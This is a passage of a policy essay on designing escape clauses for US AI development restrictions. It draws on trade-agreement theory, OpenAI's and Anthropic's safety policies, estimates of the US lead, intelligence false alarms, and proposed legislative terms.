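In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner published a theoretical model of escape clauses in trade agreements. Governments in the model cannot predict when domestic industries will demand protection from imports. An escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, because a government under unusual pressure can suspend its obligations temporarily instead of abandoning them. But this works only if governments have to give something up to use the clause, such as by compensating trading partners, because otherwise they would use it all the time.

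As a simplified example, suppose that suspending a restriction is worth 2 to a government in a normal year and 30 in a crisis, which happens one year in ten. Preserving the agreement is worth 20.

- With no clause, the government breaks the agreement in the first crisis, because 30 is more than 20. The agreement lasts ten years on average.
- With a free clause, the government suspends the restriction every year.
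- With a clause that costs 10, it suspends the restriction only in a crisis, and the agreement survives.

Any cost between 2 and 20 would have this effect. Above 20, the government would rather break the agreement than pay.

The result only partly applies to AI. A government can undo much of the effect of a year's extra tariffs, but not a year of AI training, so the penalty for using an AI clause should be closer to the upper end of the range. A domestic law also has no treaty partner to compensate, so legislators would have to create the penalty themselves.

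### The companies' own clauses

Two AI companies already have safety policies that take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rodriguez cites this provision as an example of how competition discourages companies from slowing down. To use the provision, though, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

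These conditions make the provision much narrower than a general right to match rivals, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies copied the last condition, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and the industry would end up close to that developer's level without anyone breaking a rule.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If "significant" means six months and the top companies are three months apart, none of them would have to pause under this policy, however dangerous their models are. Anthropic has postponed its next training run even though its lead is probably small, so it can be more cautious than its policy requires.

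OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has released, which outsiders can test. Anthropic's depends on how far behind the rival is, which is harder to measure but gives earlier warning.

### An example with a lead of 6 to 12 months

Suppose US developers are 6 to 12 months ahead of their nearest Chinese rival. That range comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, in an argument quoted by the blogger thezvi. Habryka thinks it absurd to expect one country to solve alignment with a lead that short. Now suppose a US law halves the pace of US developers for eight months, while the rival keeps moving at the pace they had before the law. The lead would shrink by four months, to between two and eight months.

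The law could require the government to keep a reserve of, say, three months. Let *L* be the lead, *R* the reserve, *g* the rival's pace and *f* the restricted US pace, both as multiples of the unrestricted US pace. Developers reach the reserve after

*t* = (*L* − *R*)/(*g* − *f*)

months. The table gives the results for a law that halves the US pace (*f* = 0.5).

| Rival's behaviour | Rival's pace, *g* | Time until the reserve, 6-month lead | Time until the reserve, 12-month lead |
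|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the earlier US pace | 1 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Speeds up by half | 1.5 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Gets half its progress by copying US models | 0.75 | 12 months | 36 months |

In two of the six cases, the US lead would fall to the reserve before the eight-month restriction ended. If the rival moved at the earlier US pace and the US began with a six-month lead, the clause would take effect with two months of the restriction left. When the clause takes effect depends as much on the rival's pace as on the size of the lead. If the rival relies heavily on copying, slowing the US frontier also slows the rival, so the restriction reduces the US lead by much less than it seems to.

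A state with a short lead could adopt a lighter restriction and still stay ahead. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to cause a two-month delay, which would cut a six-month lead to four months if the rival did not slow down at all.

Amodei has written that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. But he was describing a speed limit that rival countries would also accept. He opposes a slowdown by US companies alone if Chinese laboratories remain free to advance, The Indian Express reports. The controls he wants on chip exports and distillation are partly meant to widen the US lead over the next three to five years, which would leave more room to negotiate limits. In the formula, these controls lower *g*, so a restriction can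 last longer, but they could also make China less willing to agree to a deal like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### False alarms

In the late 1950s, many US politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead. The earlier estimates had relied heavily on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had tended to favour the higher estimates.

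An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating a rival state's chips as proof of what that state had trained. The companies that would benefit from lifting a restriction would also be among the best-informed witnesses about foreign competitors.

Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of being close enough to trigger the escape clause. An intelligence source raises the alarm 90% of the time when the rival is that close, and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the source raises the alarm, the chance that the rival is that close is 33%. If the law requires two independent sources to agree, that chance rises to 69%, but the chance of missing a real threat also rises, from 10% to 19%. A second source would help much less if it used the same satellite photographs and assumptions as the first.

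The Yamato shows the danger of demanding certainty, since the three governments had no proof of the ship while Japan was building it. They were also right to give some weight to Japan's silence. But a state may keep secrets for reasons other than hiding a violation. According to Grew, Japan's navy minister said that publishing its plans would harm national security and drag the country into an arms race. Suppose a state that is exceeding a limit would refuse to answer 95% of the time, and a state that is complying would refuse half the time. If the probability that a state is exceeding the limit was 50% before it refused, the refusal raises it to 66%. That would justify a closer look, but not lifting a restriction.

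### When the danger is the same whoever builds it

A state has more to lose by keeping a restriction when a rival makes progress, but the restricted research is no safer. Altman has written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Zvi rejects the argument that a harmful act becomes acceptable because someone else would do it anyway.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Zvi is answering, supports a global pause but opposes telling careful companies and countries to stop even if others don't. He argues that if the global pause never comes, a good outcome will be less likely without them. Zvi accepts that people should prepare for that case, but thinks stopping and raising the alarm can still help on balance. They disagree partly about whether a more careful leader would use its lead to make AI safer, which neither can test.

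How much a rival changes the case for a restriction depends on the danger. If a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, blocking an equally capable US model prevents little additional misuse. Anthropic made a similar argument about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

The argument fails when the worry is that developers will lose control of their own systems. Suppose each country's programme has an independent 5% chance of causing a global disaster. Two programmes together carry a 9.75% risk, so lifting a US restriction while a rival continues would add 4.75 percentage points. That would be worthwhile only if it prevented enough harm to outweigh the added risk, for instance by stopping a hostile state from gaining overwhelming military power. Lifting the restriction could reduce the total risk if the US programme were much safer and led the rival to stop, but if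 it made the rival hurry, each programme might become more dangerous.

The same event should therefore not lift the restrictions on every kind of research. A rival's public release of a model could justify allowing US companies to release a comparable one, but it would be a poor reason to let them train a much more capable model without working safeguards.

### Terms for an AI law

Legislators could combine the best features of these precedents in one clause. The numbers here are illustrative.

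1. The clause takes effect when the US lead falls below three months, or when a rival begins a training run that would bring it below three months. Evidence can include tests of the rival's models, chip purchases, satellite images and intelligence reports. A rival's boasts or its refusal to answer questions are not enough by themselves.
2. An independent panel certifies the evidence, with security clearances and no financial interest in AI companies. It needs at least two independent sources and must publish its conclusion and level of confidence. Companies can submit evidence but cannot vote.
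3. The government gives 30 days' notice and offers the rival a chance to disprove the finding through inspections.
4. The regulator relaxes only the limits that affect the lead, and only as far as needed to preserve the reserve.
5. The relaxation lasts six months. The old limits then return automatically, as under snap-back, unless the panel certifies the threat again.
6. A developer that uses the relaxation must devote computing power equal to a fifth of the extra amount it uses to safety research chosen by the regulator.

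The 30-day notice is shorter than the three months in the naval treaty because delay does more harm here. If research runs at half speed while a rival's runs at full speed, three months of notice would reduce the lead by 1.5 months, while 30 days would reduce it by half a month. The government should begin talks before the lead shrinks to the reserve, or even the shorter notice will reduce the reserve.

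The government may be able to preserve its reserve without lifting the whole restriction. If the rival moves at 80% of the unrestricted US pace, US developers can keep their lead by moving at 80% too. But if the rival matches that pace, US developers can keep their lead only by moving at full speed, and the government has to choose between its reserve and its safeguards. The law should make that choice in advance for the most dangerous work. For example, a developer that has failed its safety tests could stay under restriction even if the lead disappears.

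In Rosendorff and Milner's model, using an escape clause has to carry a cost, and here the computing requirement is that cost. Companies would press for the clause at every opportunity if a fifth proved too little, and would lobby Congress to repeal the law instead if it proved too much. The government would also need a reason to use the clause sparingly, so the law could require a vote in Congress before a second six-month relaxation.

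Rules on security and monitoring should stay in force throughout. Relaxing protection against theft to preserve the United States' lead could let the rival steal the model that lead depends on.
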